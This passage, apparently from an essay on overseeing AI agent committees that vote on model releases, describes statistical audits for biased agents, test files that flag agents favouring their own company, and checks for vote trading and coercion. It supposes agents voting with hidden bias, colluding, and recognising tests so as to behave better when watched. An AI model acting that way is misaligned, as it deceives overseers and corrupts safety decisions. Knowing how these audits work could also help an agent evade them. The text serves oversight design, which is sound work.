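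An overseer that scores members' accuracy from sealed records could replace those observers. Judging from the model, the staff who score a committee of five should not know the members' conflicts of interest, so that they do not excuse biased mistakes. Other staff could use the conflicts to look for bias. The scoring would influence the agents only if the overseer used it to decide which of them kept their seats.

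### Finding bias from totals

An overseer can detect a biased member without opening any ballots by comparing panels that include the member with panels that do not, as Zitzewitz did for skating judges. This requires panel membership to vary between cases. If the committee draws five members at random from a pool of ten for each case, each member serves on about half the panels, and no one can steer a member toward particular cases.

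Suppose, as before, that one agent votes yes 90% of the time on borderline cases and a typical member does so 50% of the time. Having the agent on a panel then raises the average number of yes votes by 0.4, and the variance for an evenly split panel whose members vote independently is again about 1.25. With n panels of each kind, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√(1.25/n + 1.25/n) = √(2.5/n).

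For a shift of 0.4 to equal two standard errors, the overseer needs about 63 panels with the agent and 63 without it. Even then, it would miss a real shift of this size about half the time. To catch it 80% of the time, it would need about 123 panels of each kind. The overseer would need more if the members tended to vote alike, because the totals would then vary more from case to case.

The overseer can run this test without seeing the result of any single case. The key holders can multiply the encrypted totals from all 63 panels with the agent and decrypt only the sum, then do the same for the 63 without it. The overseer learns two numbers, which together cover 630 votes.

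A flagged member may still be fair. With a threshold of two standard errors, chance would flag about 5% of fair members, so a pool of ten fair members would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. A flag should therefore lead to further tests or justify opening a few records, but not lead straight to removal.

A committee that decides two releases a year would need 63 years to complete the smaller test. Testing copies of its members would work better. The overseer could give the copies two versions of each safety file that differ only in the name of the company that benefits. If an agent changed its vote on six files, each time in favor of its own company, a pattern this one-sided would have about a 3% chance of arising by accident. An agent might recognize the test and behave better than usual, so the files should look as much like real cases as possible.

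The same approach can reveal vote trading. The key holders could compare how often each pair of members agreed on cases involving their own companies with how often they agreed on all other cases, and report only the pairs with a large difference. Combining many cases is important because small favors are hard to see in a single one.

If a committee publishes its vote counts, any deploying organization can compare panels that included its agent with panels that didn't. The organization usually knows when its agent served, so after about 126 cases, 63 of each kind, it could tell whether the agent was more inclined to vote yes than other members. If the committee published only verdicts, the organization would need about 89 cases of each kind. Giving the totals only to the overseer and, where possible, hiding which members served on which case would protect the votes better.

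### Signs of coercion

Coercion evidence is a more modest goal than coercion resistance. The procedure should leave signs that let an overseer tell whether coercion occurred and roughly how common it was, even if the procedure fails to stop a company from coercing its agent.

The easiest check is to search the instructions registered before each vote for orders to vote yes or claims that the company will find out how the agent voted. If the committee uses secret credentials, two conflicting ballots with the same valid credential suggest that someone else has obtained it. Agents that repeatedly fail to vote on cases that matter to their companies also deserve attention.

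Overseers can look for signs of retaliation after the vote. The committee could require companies to report every time they retrain or replace an agent, and why. Suppose that companies with a stake in release replaced their agents soon after 8 of 10 rejections but only 2 of 10 approvals. If replacements were unrelated to verdicts, a pattern at least this strong in that direction would occur only about 1% of the time. A company could blame any one replacement on poor performance, as Cardiganshire's landlords did with their evictions, but the overall pattern would be harder to explain.

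A company that privately trains its agent to vote yes leaves few of these signs, so a clean audit does not prove that nobody applied pressure. If signs of coercion automatically canceled a vote, a rival that wanted to delay a release could plant some. It would be safer for a substitute to vote in the affected agent's place, and for the committee to penalize the company only after an investigation.

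### Logging duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace problems and monitor how the system works. Companies that provide or deploy these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

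A committee that decides whether to release an AI model may not be high-risk under the Act, but one that screens job applicants probably would be. Leaving its members' logs with the deploying organizations would defeat the secret ballot, because the logs could reveal how members voted.

The Act does not clearly require this. A deploying organization must keep only the logs under its control, and in a private session the neutral host controls them. The host could encrypt the logs and store them for the overseers, who would open them only on the stated grounds. Regulators might decide that the host or the committee was the real deployer, so the founding agreement should specify who keeps the logs and who answers to the authorities. The three-year limit proposed for the release committee would exceed the six-month minimum.
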